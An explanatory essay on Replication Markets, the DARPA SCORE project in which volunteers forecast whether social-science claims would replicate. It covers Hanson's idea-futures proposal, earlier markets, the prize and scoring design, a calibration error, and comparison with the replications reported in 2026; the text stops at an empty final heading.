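# Lessons from Replication Markets for running crowd forecasts and using them in institutions

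## From Hanson's proposal to the first replication markets, 1990 to 2018

From 2019 to 2020, Replication Markets asked volunteers to forecast whether about 3,000 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences would hold up in a new test. The volunteers answered paid surveys and traded in play-money markets with cash prizes. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the project through a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). The department uses social science in its planning and wanted a number for each claim to indicate how far it could rely on the finding. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* lists Replication Markets as one of two SCORE teams that collected human forecasts. Three other teams tried machine learning.

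Only about 5% of the claims would be tested, according to *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020). *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) gives counts of roughly 100 replications with new data and 150 with existing datasets, which come to about 8%. Anyone who runs a large forecasting effort faces a similar problem. They have far more questions than answers, and they must give the crowd a reason to keep working while the answers are years away. The problem was acute for Replication Markets, but unlike most such efforts, it has a set of results, published in 2026, to compare its forecasts with.

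### Replications, and prices as probabilities

A replication is a new test of a published claim on different data. SCORE counted one as successful if the effect pointed the same way as the original and was statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.05. This means that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Journals mostly print significant results, so they publish many flukes and overstate the size of real effects. In the large replication projects of the 2010s, between 36% and 62% of findings replicated.

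A market needs an outcome to pay out on, and a yes-or-no verdict is easy to use but crude. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who shared the project's invitation in *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, disliked the labels "success" and "failure" because a claim can be true even if a study offers no good evidence for it.

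Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, used rain to explain how such a market works. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains on Monday and the other pays $10 if it doesn't, so the bank risks nothing. The buyer keeps one coupon and sells the other. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance of rain, because at that chance the coupon would pay $3.20 on average. Someone who believes the chance is 50% values the coupon at $5 and buys, which raises the price. Someone who believes it is 10% sells, which lowers it. The price only approximates a probability, since it also depends on how much money each trader has and how each feels about risk.

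### What Hanson wanted to replace

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, wrote the paper as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute in California. A journal version, *Could gambling save science?* (1995), followed five years later. He complained that academic careers reward a good story more than a correct one, because publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today. Someone whose unpopular idea proves correct twenty years later may have left the field long before because they couldn't get a post. Peer reviewers risk nothing by their judgements. Hanson asked readers to imagine manufacturers choosing products this way, with anonymous rivals voting on each proposal and losing nothing when the product flops. He also thought that because grant applicants must describe in some detail what they are going to discover, real exploration happens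 where funders can't see it.

Hanson proposed that scientists bet on claims in markets he called "idea futures". Their gains and losses would provide some of the accounting he wanted from a reputation system, with the largest gains going to people who were right before others agreed. If a share pays $1 when a claim comes true, a person who buys it at 5 cents gains 95 cents, while a person who waits until everyone agrees and buys at 95 cents gains 5 cents. A person who bets wrongly loses money. He found a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians, shut out of the British schools, challenged the established doctors to divide several hundred patients by lot, treat half each, count the funerals and settle a wager of 300 florins.

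His main example was Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. In a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of one to four, which would have meant claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. Geologists who called the theory impossible could have lowered that figure only by betting against him, not by ridiculing him. Hanson admitted that the reward might come late, since Wegener "or his children" could have sold the bets once the evidence favored the theory.

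The part of the paper most relevant to institutions is about funders. In Hanson's invented example, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino. It subsidises a betting market on the answer and leaves laboratories to decide whether to investigate and how. The market price implies a chance of about 5% that the mass exceeds a certain threshold. A laboratory works out that it could settle the matter for $300,000, does the experiment in secret, and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. It bets against a high mass, which brings the price down to 2.5%, then publishes its result and argues its case until the price reaches 0.7%, and sells. It makes a profit of $400,000 on the bets.

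Arthur Diamond, a critic, said it was unclear how the foundation's money would reach the laboratory. Hanson (1995) replied in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* that the funder would pay for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at a price set by what it has already sold. Whoever arrives first with relevant information can trade against the program at a profit, even if nobody else trades. Hanson called the program's bankroll an "information prize", one that many winners can share. As with other prizes, the funder need not vet or supervise researchers, and the researchers carry the risk of finding nothing. He admitted it was "an open question" whether the better incentives would outweigh the cost of wording questions, judging them and monitoring prices.

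### His replies to the objections

More than half of the 1990 paper deals with objections. On manipulation, Hanson imagined a food company that wants to bury evidence that peanut butter is deadly. To hold down the price of that claim, the company would have to keep betting against people who know better, with no obvious limit on its losses, and its own employees could quietly bet against it. Rich traders who push a price away from the truth lose money to those who trade against them. The argument is sound as long as someone informed is watching the market, which is least certain where trading is thin.

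Another objection was that there would be too little trading. Hanson again pointed to the market maker, which lets people trade without waiting for a partner. He argued that even $100 of bets on a question produces a visible price and some reason to be honest, but he granted that in a thin market a small purchase can move the price sharply against the buyer. Both replies relied largely on the example of stock and commodity markets, because almost nobody had tried betting on science.

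Hanson wanted each question to name in advance the judges who would settle disputes over who had won, so that traders could avoid judges they distrusted. The judging fee would come out of the stakes, which gives traders a reason to sell before the verdict. Where the stakes are too small to pay a judge, he suggested a lottery. Suppose a market holds $10, the judge costs $5, and the rules cap the fee at 10%. The whole $10 is gambled on a one-in-five chance at $50. If the gamble wins, every coupon is worth five times as much and the fee covers the judge. If it loses, every coupon is worthless and no judge is needed. A trader's expected winnings stay the same, so traders still have a reason to bet honestly even though most questions never reach a judge. A project with 3,000 claims and a couple of hundred replications would need this part of the paper most, though it looked like a technicality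 in 1990.

Gambling law remained an obstacle to Hanson's proposal. As far as he knew, bets on science were legal only in Britain. He pointed out that life insurance and commodity futures had also fallen under gambling bans until their advocates won exemptions. He was also working on an e-mail game played for "bragging rights", though he granted that incentives without money are suspect. The experimenters who later ran replication markets gave each trader a stake, so nobody had to risk their own money.

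### Four experiments, 103 findings

Nobody tried the idea on replications for more than twenty years. The journalist Ed Yong, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015), traces the first attempt to a conversation in a bar. The economist Anna Dreber called a well-publicized psychology result "cute, but unlikely to be true" and wondered how good her instincts were, and Thomas Pfeiffer brought up Hanson's paper.

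Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to replicate. They opened 23 markets in November 2012 and 21 in October 2014, for two weeks each time, with 47 and 45 active traders. Each trader first filled in a survey, giving a probability for every study, and then received $100 to trade with. A share paid $1 if the study replicated. The market maker used Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which sets the price at

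price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

where s is the number of "yes" shares it has sold, net of "no" shares, and b controls how hard the price is to move. With b at 100, a trader who spent $10 could move a price from 50% to about 55%, and one who spent the whole $100 on a single study could move it to 82%. The formula also caps the sponsor's loss. On a market that opens at 50% the most the program can lose is b times the natural logarithm of 2, or about $69 here, so a funder knows the largest possible bill in advance.

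By publication, 41 of the replications were complete. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right on 29 of them, or 71%. The average survey answer was right on 58%, and weighting the answers by self-rated expertise lowered that to 50%.

Three more experiments had been run by 2018, each with $50 stakes. One covered experimental economics, one covered social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and one ran alongside Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled all four. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote in *replication markets*, a post on his blog ctwardy, that the team had used this knowledge in the project and that it just took a while to publish. The pooled figures are therefore a fair guide to what the organisers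 believed in 2019.

| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* papers | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

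The gap between 73% and 66% is seven findings out of 103 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The markets' average error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome of 0 or 1, was significantly smaller, at 0.384 against 0.423. The two measures can disagree because a hit rate ignores confidence. If a finding replicates, a survey average of 60% and a price of 80% both count as one hit, but their errors are 0.4 and 0.2. Prices were further from 50% than survey averages were, which mostly brought them closer to the outcomes. The difference looked modest on the Brier score (the squared error, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25). Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer (2019) reported 0.192 for markets and 0.205 for surveys in a conference poster, *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys*. When they kept only the quarter of respondents whose answers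 varied most from study to study, the survey scored 0.181, better than the market. They found that subset after the fact, so the result is only a hint that careful weighting of surveys might do as well as trading.

Traders were too optimistic. The average price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Most of the errors were findings that traders expected to replicate but that failed. Of the 72 findings priced above 50%, 25 failed to replicate, while only 3 of the 31 priced below 50% succeeded, so a low price was a more reliable signal than a high one. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the replications themselves may partly explain the gap. The psychology and economics projects chose samples large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect at its published size, but published effect sizes tend to be too large, so the replications probably missed some true but smaller effects.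 *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found similar optimism in a later set of replications, with a market forecast of 70% against an actual rate of 57%.

When the first results came out, Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that the only real way to learn whether a hypothesis is true is to run an experiment, and that traders who haven't run one contribute only opinion. The hit rates partly answer this, because they show that informed opinion about a published paper, its sample size and its plausibility carries information. But Hanson's neutrino laboratory earned its profit by running an experiment, and nobody in the replication markets ran one in order to trade. The four studies are therefore evidence that markets can collect what researchers already suspect, but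 they did not test whether a subsidised market would draw out new research. The results of new experiments may also be harder to forecast. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) had 39 traders bet on 22 hypotheses in fresh experiments, and neither markets nor surveys did well.

### Early trades and p-values

Two further results shaped the design of Replication Markets. One was that most of the improvement in prices came early. On the 2019 poster, Gordon and colleagues reported that 95% of the reduction in error came within 31 hours of opening. Their fuller analysis found slower progress, with 65% of the improvement in the first hour and 90% within 161 hours, just under a week. After that, prices fluctuated without becoming more accurate. Prices may have improved so early because the traders had just answered a survey on the same studies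 and had already formed opinions. The result meant that markets could be short and that a closing price was partly noise. For their first markets, in August 2019, Gordon and colleagues committed in advance to averaging prices over the second half of trading.

The other result was that findings with an original p-value at or below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, and the rest 28% of the time. Gordon and colleagues took that threshold from an existing proposal for stricter significance tests, so they had not tuned it to fit these 103 findings. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) calculated that the rule "bet on success if p is below 0.005" was right on 74 of the 103, one fewer than the markets, and the rule costs almost nothing to apply. Its predictions of failure were right 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the markets, but its predictions of success were right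 slightly more often than theirs. A statistical model that combined the markets with the p-value did better than either alone, which means that traders had information beyond the p-value but had not made full use of the p-value itself.

In *Aschwanden's teaser subtitle*, another post on the ctwardy blog, Twardy explained that the organisers would open each market in the new project at a price computed from the original p-value by a two-step rule. The rule had been 60% to 70% accurate on its own. Under the scoring rule, traders earn points only by moving the price closer to the outcome, so forecasters who merely repeated what the p-value implied would earn nothing.

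## Recruiting and paying forecasters, 2019 to 2020

The organisers divided the 3,000 claims into ten rounds of about 300. Each round had a week of surveys and two weeks of trading, followed by a week off. The first surveys opened on 9 September 2019, and the team planned to close the last markets at the end of May 2020. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis, sets out the rules, which Gordon helped to design. A separate SCORE team planned about 100 replications with new data, roughly ten per round. The forecasting team did not know which claims that team would choose.

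### Who signed up

The organisers hoped for 500 forecasters. They advertised on mailing lists, Twitter and blogs, and on SciStarter, a website that lists research projects open to volunteers. Entry was free. A post on the forum LessWrong, *help forecast study replication in this social science*, promised more than $100,000 in prizes, paid through Google Pay, and suggested that the new markets could beat 80% accuracy.

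By mid-August 2019, 478 people had signed up. Gordon and colleagues reported that 226 of them completed an opening survey about the replication rates of whole fields and periods, and that about 217 people traded in the market that followed. About 300 people did at least one of the two. Four in five survey takers were academics, mostly early or mid-career, and a third had been involved in a replication study. More than half were interested in psychology and 44% in economics. Only about two dozen people each were interested in political science, education, and sociology and criminology, which is not many for fields that each account for a tenth or more of the journals in a project like this.

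In the opening market, forecasters made about 1,730 trades on 12 questions, or eight per trader. A monthly round had 300 claims, so the same number of trades would come to fewer than six per claim.

Anyone willing to put in the hours could therefore have a large influence. A forecaster who writes as Alvaro de Menard skimmed 2,578 papers for the project at about two and a half minutes each, or 107 hours. De Menard reported coming first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds, though the market rankings must have been provisional until the replications were finished. Markets are supposed to give more influence to people who forecast well, so one person's large influence isn't a flaw in itself, but on many claims the crowd may have been only a handful of people, one of whom skimmed nearly every paper.

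### Reasons to come back

The surveys came in batches of ten claims, from a single journal where possible. The organisers assigned each forecaster a first batch based on preferences given at sign-up, and anyone who finished it could choose another. At de Menard's pace, a batch took 25 minutes.

Each batch had prizes of $80, $40, $20 and $20 for the four best forecasters, which the team planned to pay once that round's markets had closed. Each round had about 30 batches. If each of the 226 people from the opening survey had done one batch, seven or eight of them would have competed for each set of four prizes, so an ordinary participant had a fair chance of being paid within a month. To be eligible, forecasters had to answer at least nine of the ten questions.

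Steady contributors also received up to 30% more points to trade with. In August and September 2020, the team ran an extra round on 100 COVID-19 claims. It planned four weeks of trading and gave forecasters 100 points at the start and 40 more halfway through, which gave people who had spent everything in the first week a reason to return.

Prizes were a small part of the project's cost. Survey prizes were $4,800 a round and market prizes were due to be $9,000, so ten rounds would come to $138,000, or $46 per claim. An organiser replying to readers on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science said the project cost about $660 per forecast, mostly for salaries, while a full replication cost about $10,000. The organiser hoped to bring the cost per forecast below $100.

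### Free points, cash prizes and ethics review

As in the earlier experiments, forecasters staked only what the organisers gave them, so they could win cash but not lose it. In the United States, a free contest with prizes raises fewer legal problems than a real-money market on events, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates. The drawback is that people who know nothing have no reason to stay out when their free points are about to expire, whereas the risk of losing their own money would give them one.

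Real-money event markets have since grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Sports made up 81% of the trading on one large exchange, Kalshi, and 37% on another, Polymarket. Those traders seem unlikely to turn to thousands of obscure journal articles without a subsidy, so a project like Replication Markets would probably still have to pay its own forecasters.

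The forecasters were also research participants, so the project was subject to an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people. After the Round 6 surveys, the organisers held back the markets for additional review by the board. The markets opened on 13 April 2020 and ran for two weeks. The delay left a gap between the surveys and the trading, whereas in other rounds traders came to the market with the claims fresh in their minds.

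### What 300 points could buy

Each forecaster received 300 points per round and lost whatever they hadn't spent when the market closed. The market maker followed the same rule as in the earlier experiments, with powers of 2 in place of powers of e and with b, which sets how hard the price is to move, again at 100. A trader who pushes the price up from p to q pays

cost = b × log2((1 − p) / (1 − q))

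Markets opened at 0.8 for claims with an original p-value of 0.001 or less, at 0.4 for p-values above 0.001 and up to 0.01, and at 0.3 for the rest. The organisers had planned to open them at the survey estimates, but found that this made the experiment messy.

Suppose a claim opens at 0.4 and a forecaster thinks the right figure is 0.6. Buying until the price reaches 0.6 costs 58.5 points and yields 117 shares, at an average price of 0.5. If another team tests the claim and it replicates, the shares pay 117 points. A budget of 300 points covers five such trades, in a round with 300 claims. If nobody spent points on a claim, it closed at its opening price, which reflected only the p-value.

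The prize pool was $900 for each claim that resolved, or about $9,000 a round, and forecasters were to share it in proportion to the points they won. Twardy told forecasters on ctwardy that this differed from betting on horses, where one person's gain is another's loss. That was true of points, because the market maker supplied them, so ten people who all pushed a price in the right direction would all win some. But the dollar pool for a given set of results was fixed, so every point one forecaster won made everyone else's points worth a little less.

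From Round 6, the markets also paid out on replications that used similar existing datasets. The organisers expected about 125 claims to resolve under this wider definition and cut the pool to $750 per resolving claim.

### Shares in untested claims

If nobody tested a claim, neither its "yes" nor its "no" shares paid anything. With ten tests expected among 300 claims, a forecaster who put the whole budget into five claims had an 84% chance that none of them would be tested, so it was safer to spread the points across many claims.

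Paying nothing for untested claims does not discourage honest forecasting if every claim is equally likely to be tested. Let t be the chance that a claim is tested, r the forecaster's own probability that it would replicate, and p the price of a "yes" share. A point spent on "yes" shares returns t × r / p on average. If t is the same for every claim, the best purchases are those where r is highest relative to p, which is what the organisers wanted.

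The incentive changes if some claims are more likely to be tested than others. Suppose claim A trades at 0.4, and a forecaster thinks it has a 60% chance of being true but a 2% chance of being tested. A point spent on A returns 0.03 points on average. Claim B trades at 0.5, which the forecaster thinks is right, and has a 6% chance of being tested. A point spent on B returns 0.06 points on average. The forecaster does better by buying shares in B and leaving the wrong price on A alone. Refunding the stakes on untested claims would remove the profit on B, but a forecaster with a limited budget would still look first for mistakes in the claims most likely to be tested.

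The invitation to forecasters described the choice of claims as random, but Gordon explained that the coordinators started from a stratified random sample of 600 claims and matched them to researchers with the right expertise and resources. A short questionnaire study is presumably easier to match with a researcher than one that followed families for a decade, so forecasters could try to guess which claims would be tested. The organisers saw this risk, and in the first five rounds they asked forecasters in the survey whether each claim was more or less likely than average to be chosen for a direct replication. They planned to check whether these guesses were correct and whether forecasters had bought more shares in the claims that were tested.

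### How people traded

In 2017, a trader in an earlier replication market described keeping a spreadsheet of the market's prices, their own prices, and the difference. They bought where the gap was large and spent less where they felt unsure. Twardy passed on similar advice from two earlier forecasting markets, SciCast and DAGGRE. DAGGRE's best forecaster also kept a spreadsheet of estimates, but moved each price only halfway towards their estimate and then waited, in case other traders knew something they didn't. A SciCast user earned many of their points with a simple program that moved prices halfway back after wild trades by new accounts, although its first version lost thousands of points to a clever opponent.

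Twardy also pointed out that ten trades of three percentage points cost less than one of thirty. According to the formula, this is true when the ten trades are on different claims. Raising ten prices from 0.40 to 0.43 costs 74 points and buys 178 shares, while raising a single price from 0.40 to 0.70 costs 100 points and buys 181 shares. On a single claim, ten small trades cost the same as one large trade, unless someone else pushes the price back in between.

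His other suggestion, the Kelly rule, suits Replication Markets less well. Gamblers use the rule to decide how much to stake on each bet so that their money grows as fast as possible without running out. It assumes that they can reinvest their winnings. In Replication Markets, no bet paid out during the game and unspent points expired, so forecasters gained nothing by holding points back.

### Scoring surveys without answers

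The team paid survey prizes every month, so it had to rank forecasters before anyone knew any of the outcomes. It used surrogate scoring, which *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) adapted from methods for training machine-learning models on mislabelled data. The method replaces the missing outcome with a stand-in based on other people's answers. The stand-in is often wrong, but if the scorer knows how often, a correction can cancel the errors on average.

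Let e1 be the chance that the stand-in is "no" for a claim that would replicate, and e0 the chance that it is "yes" for a claim that would not. Write S(yes) for the ordinary score that a forecast earns if the claim replicates, and S(no) for its score if the claim fails. The surrogate score is

with a "yes" stand-in: [(1 − e0) × S(yes) − e1 × S(no)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

with a "no" stand-in: [(1 − e1) × S(no) − e0 × S(yes)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

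Suppose S is one minus the squared error, so that higher is better. A forecast of 80% then scores 0.96 if the claim replicates and 0.36 if it fails. With e1 at 0.3 and e0 at 0.2, the surrogate score is 1.32 when the stand-in is "yes" and 0.12 when it is "no". For a claim that would replicate, the stand-in is "yes" 70% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.7 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.96. For a claim that would fail, it is 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.36. These averages equal the scores that the real outcomes would have given, so an honest forecast still gives the highest expected score.

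The correction adds noise. The two possible scores in the example are twice as far apart as the real ones, and the gap grows as the stand-in gets worse. Over a batch of ten claims, who received the $80 could easily depend on luck.

The scorer also has to estimate the error rates from the answers. Liu and Chen use three frequencies: how often one forecaster answers "yes" on a claim, how often two both do, and how often three all do. Suppose 40% of claims would replicate and the error rates are those above. Forecasters then answer "yes" 40% of the time, pairs agree on "yes" for 22% of claims, and trios for 14%. If the answers were unrelated to the truth, the last two figures would be 16% and 6%. The scorer uses the extra agreement to estimate how accurate the answers are. The scorer also needs to know whether more or fewer than half of the claims are true, because otherwise a crowd that got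 everything wrong would look the same as one that got everything right.

This reasoning depends on forecasters making mistakes independently. Forecasters who all trust the same misleading p-value also agree more often than chance, and the method would count that agreement as accuracy. Liu and Chen's formulas also fail when exactly half of the claims are true, which is close to the 49% that survey takers expected for SCORE as a whole. They suggest adding some questions with known answers to move the share away from half.

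In Replication Markets the stand-in worked like a coin weighted by the crowd's average answer, and the team averaged each forecaster's score over both sides. For payments, the team replaced the squared error with a score based on ranks. Under either method, a forecaster's score depended a good deal on other people's answers. With squared errors and the error rates above, a forecaster who knew that the crowd's average would be 60% would do best to answer 80%, whatever they believed about the claim. An organiser conceded that the survey could in principle become a contest to guess what others would say, but thought that exploiting this would take a lot of coordination and that the truth was probably a good bet.

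In Round 8 the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of that round's surveys. They thought it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, but less than they had feared in both cases. Liu and Chen's method can catch the crudest kind of collusion, in which everyone gives the same answer to every question, because the estimated error rates then add up to one and nobody is paid. A group that supplies a third of the answers and varies them from question to question is harder to catch, because its members' agreement looks like knowledge. The surveys were an easier target than the markets because registration was free and the survey prizes came quickly.

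### The wait for market prizes

The market prizes depended on the results of the replications, which the pandemic delayed. Gordon wrote in 2021 that the other teams expected to finish them in 2022. On that schedule, someone who traded in September 2019 would wait more than two years to learn what their shares were worth. The Center for Open Science reported the programme's main results only in 2026. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compare the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. The organisers had set aside about two thirds of the prize money for the markets, so forecasters could not expect most of it to be paid for years.

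## Combining surveys and trades, and the test against replications, 2019 to 2026

DARPA received its forecasts without waiting for the replications. For every claim, the team calculated ten confidence scores, each an estimate from 0 to 1 of the chance that the claim would replicate. Nobody knew in 2019 which way of combining the answers would work best, so the team submitted several and planned to compare them later. Gordon, who calculated many of the scores, gives the formulas.

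### From prices and answers to scores

The simplest market score was the closing price, but it depended on whoever traded last, perhaps someone using up points that were about to expire. Another score averaged the price over the second half of the trading period, weighting each price by how long it stood. If a claim's price is 0.4 for six days and a trade moves it to 0.7 for the seventh, the closing price is 0.7 but the average is 0.44.

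For the surveys, the team used the plain average as a baseline and sent DARPA more selective scores. To produce one of these scores, it ranked forecasters by surrogate scoring, the method behind the survey prizes, and averaged the answers of the top 10% of each claim's respondents, or of the top five if that was more people. The 10% rule applied only when more than 50 people answered, so on most claims this score was probably the average of five answers.

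Another score gave more weight to people whose answers varied more within a batch of ten claims, because such people had forecast better in the past. Someone who alternates between 20% and 80% has a variance of 0.09, while someone who alternates between 45% and 55% has a variance of 0.0025 and gets one thirty-sixth of the weight. If only these two people answer a claim, the first with 80% and the second with 45%, the score is 79%. Someone who knows nothing and guesses 20% or 80% gets as much weight as an expert whose answers vary by the same amount.

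The "surprisingly popular" method used a second survey question, which asked what share of forecasters would answer above 50% on the main one. The idea is that when an opinion is more common than people expected, some people probably know something that the rest don't. The team doubled the average answer to the main question and subtracted the average answer to the second. If forecasters gave a claim a 60% chance on average but expected only half of the others to go above 50%, the result was 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7. The team treated this as the claim's chance of being true, ranked forecasters by how closely their answers fitted it, and averaged the answers of the top-ranked forecasters.

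The team dropped one of its planned scores early. In the first five rounds, the survey asked separately about replications with new data and replications with similar existing data, and this score switched between the two answers. The team found little evidence that forecasters distinguished between the two kinds of replication, so it cut the survey from seven questions to four. In place of the dropped score, it sent DARPA a "meta" score that started from the original p-value, adjusted for the claim's field and year of publication, and used no opinions about individual claims.

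The last score blended survey and market:

score = (wS × survey + wM × market) / (wS + wM)

wS = min(survey answers / 16, 1)

wM = min(trades / 25, 1)

Suppose 8 survey answers produce a score of 0.4 and 50 trades produce a score of 0.7. The weights are 0.5 and 1, so the blend is (0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7) / 1.5 = 0.6. With only six trades, the market's weight would be 0.24, and the score would depend mostly on the survey. The team's preregistration, the analysis plan it filed in advance, has "max" where these formulas have "min". This is a misprint, because according to the plan's text the weights stop growing at 16 answers and 25 trades, which is true only with "min". Using "max" also gives 0.6 for 50 trades, but it would give 0.64 for 100, and the market's influence would keep growing with every further trade.

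### The calibration error

Both halves of the blend were calibrated scores, meaning the team had already adjusted them for errors it expected. Traders in earlier studies had been too optimistic and had paid too little attention to p-values, so the team compared market prices with three benchmarks. One was the replication rate that past projects implied for claims with a similar p-value. The other two came from the meta-markets, where forecasters had predicted replication rates for whole fields and periods. The team planned to adjust prices for p-value, field and year in turn. If the average price in a category was above the benchmark, it would lower every price in that category by the difference.

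The team made these adjustments in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the adjusted probability between 0 and 1. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 45% has log-odds of −0.2. Prices averaged about 50% and the meta-markets implied about 45%, so one correction of −0.2 would have closed the gap. But the plan added together three corrections of −0.2 for the same general optimism, and the total of −0.6 lowers 50% to about 35%. In April 2020, after five full rounds, the team realised that it was lowering its forecasts for nearly every claim by 15 percentage points when the gap was only five points.

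It solved this by centring the corrections, subtracting from each one its average across all claims. A weak p-value still lowered a claim's forecast relative to the others, but the average forecast stayed at about 50%. Centring also removed the five-point reduction that the meta-markets had implied.

DARPA's main performance measure would not have revealed the mistake. It was a version of the AUC, the chance that a claim that replicated scored higher than one that did not, so it depended only on the order of the scores. Subtracting the same amount from every claim's log-odds leaves that order unchanged. But an official who read 35% as a probability would still have been misled. Anyone who applies several corrections can catch this error by comparing the average score before and after.

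### What SCORE's replications found

The average of 50% was about right. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report replications of claims from 164 papers, with a success rate of 49.3%. The rate was 49.5% among the 139 papers from the programme's first phase, which supplied the claims for Replication Markets. Opening prices based on p-values probably removed much of the optimism of the earlier markets, because traders had to spend points to raise a price from 0.3 or 0.4. But the replicated papers were not a random sample, so the close match may be partly luck.

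The corrections for field and year look less useful, because they pulled each field's average towards expectations that the replications don't support. According to Gordon, forecasters had expected replication rates to rise over time and to range from 42% in psychology and education to 58% in economics. Tyner and colleagues found the lowest rate in economics (42.5% of 24 papers) and the highest in education (63.1% of 13). With so few papers, differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.76), and the year of publication made no significant difference either.

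### The test on 37 replications

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues compared the scores with the outcomes of 37 replications. They did the same for repliCATS, the other SCORE team that collected human forecasts. That team used group discussion instead of trading. The ranges presumably cover each team's different ways of combining answers. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of claims.

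| Team | Median AUC (range) | Median accuracy (range) | Claims right out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) | 27 (25–28) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) | 25 (22–29) |

The Center for Open Science press release lists the best results as 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. The two figures seem to be swapped, since the preprint's ranges end at 78% for repliCATS and 76% for Replication Markets.

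The 73% accuracy is the same as in the pooled early studies, but it comes from only 37 claims. The 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 37 runs from about 57% to 85%, and for 25 out of 37 from about 51% to 80%. If roughly half of the claims replicated, the interval for an AUC of 0.76 runs from about 0.6 to 0.9. The test is reasonable evidence that both crowds did better than guessing, but it can't show which was better, because their median accuracies are only two claims apart. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three quarters of the time over 132 replications. With that many claims, the interval would narrow to between 67% and 82%.

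Of 1,500 eligible papers, researchers started replications for only 198 and finished 164, because many studies were too expensive or needed expertise that no available researcher had. Mody and colleagues then restricted their test to independent, high-power replications. Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and it depends mostly on sample size. A low-power replication often fails even when the claim is true, which would unfairly count against forecasters who believed it.

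This restriction excluded nearly three quarters of the 139 first-phase papers. Mody and colleagues presumably set a stricter standard for power than usual, or excluded many papers under the independence requirement. Low power by the usual standard can't explain so many exclusions, because Tyner and colleagues calculated that 86% of all the replications had at least a 75% chance of detecting the effect at its published size.

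The small number of replications also leaves the comparison of methods unsettled. The team had expected closing prices to beat opening prices, averaging and calibration to improve the prices further, and surrogate scoring to beat the plain survey average. But the best Replication Markets score in the test got only three more claims right than the worst. Even if the two scores differed on only those three claims, all three would favour the same score one time in four if the scores were equally accurate. If two scores disagreed on 15% of claims and one was really five percentage points more accurate, a project would need about 470 replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone has that many, organisers have little reason to choose a complicated score over a simple one.

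### What counts as success

The outcomes were also uncertain, because they depended on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication success and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval, a test that a replication can fail by finding a larger effect. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which is lenient because it counts the original positive result again. Forecasters bet on whether the replication would find a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By that measure, 49.3% of papers replicated, as did 55.1% of the 274 claims.

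That measure treats many real but small effects as failures. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. If the true effect is half as large, the chance falls to about 64%, so more than a third of such effects would fail the test. Forecasters can allow for this by giving a claim a 64% chance instead of 99%, but even a perfectly informed crowd would make mistakes because it couldn't know which of these replications will fail.

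In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) argues that one original study and one replication with typical sample sizes often contain too little information for a firm verdict. He reanalysed the SCORE results by combining each original study with its replication and correcting for bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs gave significant evidence of some effect.

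An institution that uses confidence scores should therefore treat them only as forecasts of replication. A score of 0.4 means a 40% chance that a large new study will find a significant effect in the same direction. The claim could still be true if the study finds no such effect. A false claim can also replicate, because the original study and its replication may share a faulty measure. DARPA wanted to know how far it could rely on a finding, which depends on more than whether the finding replicates.

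### Discussion groups instead of trading

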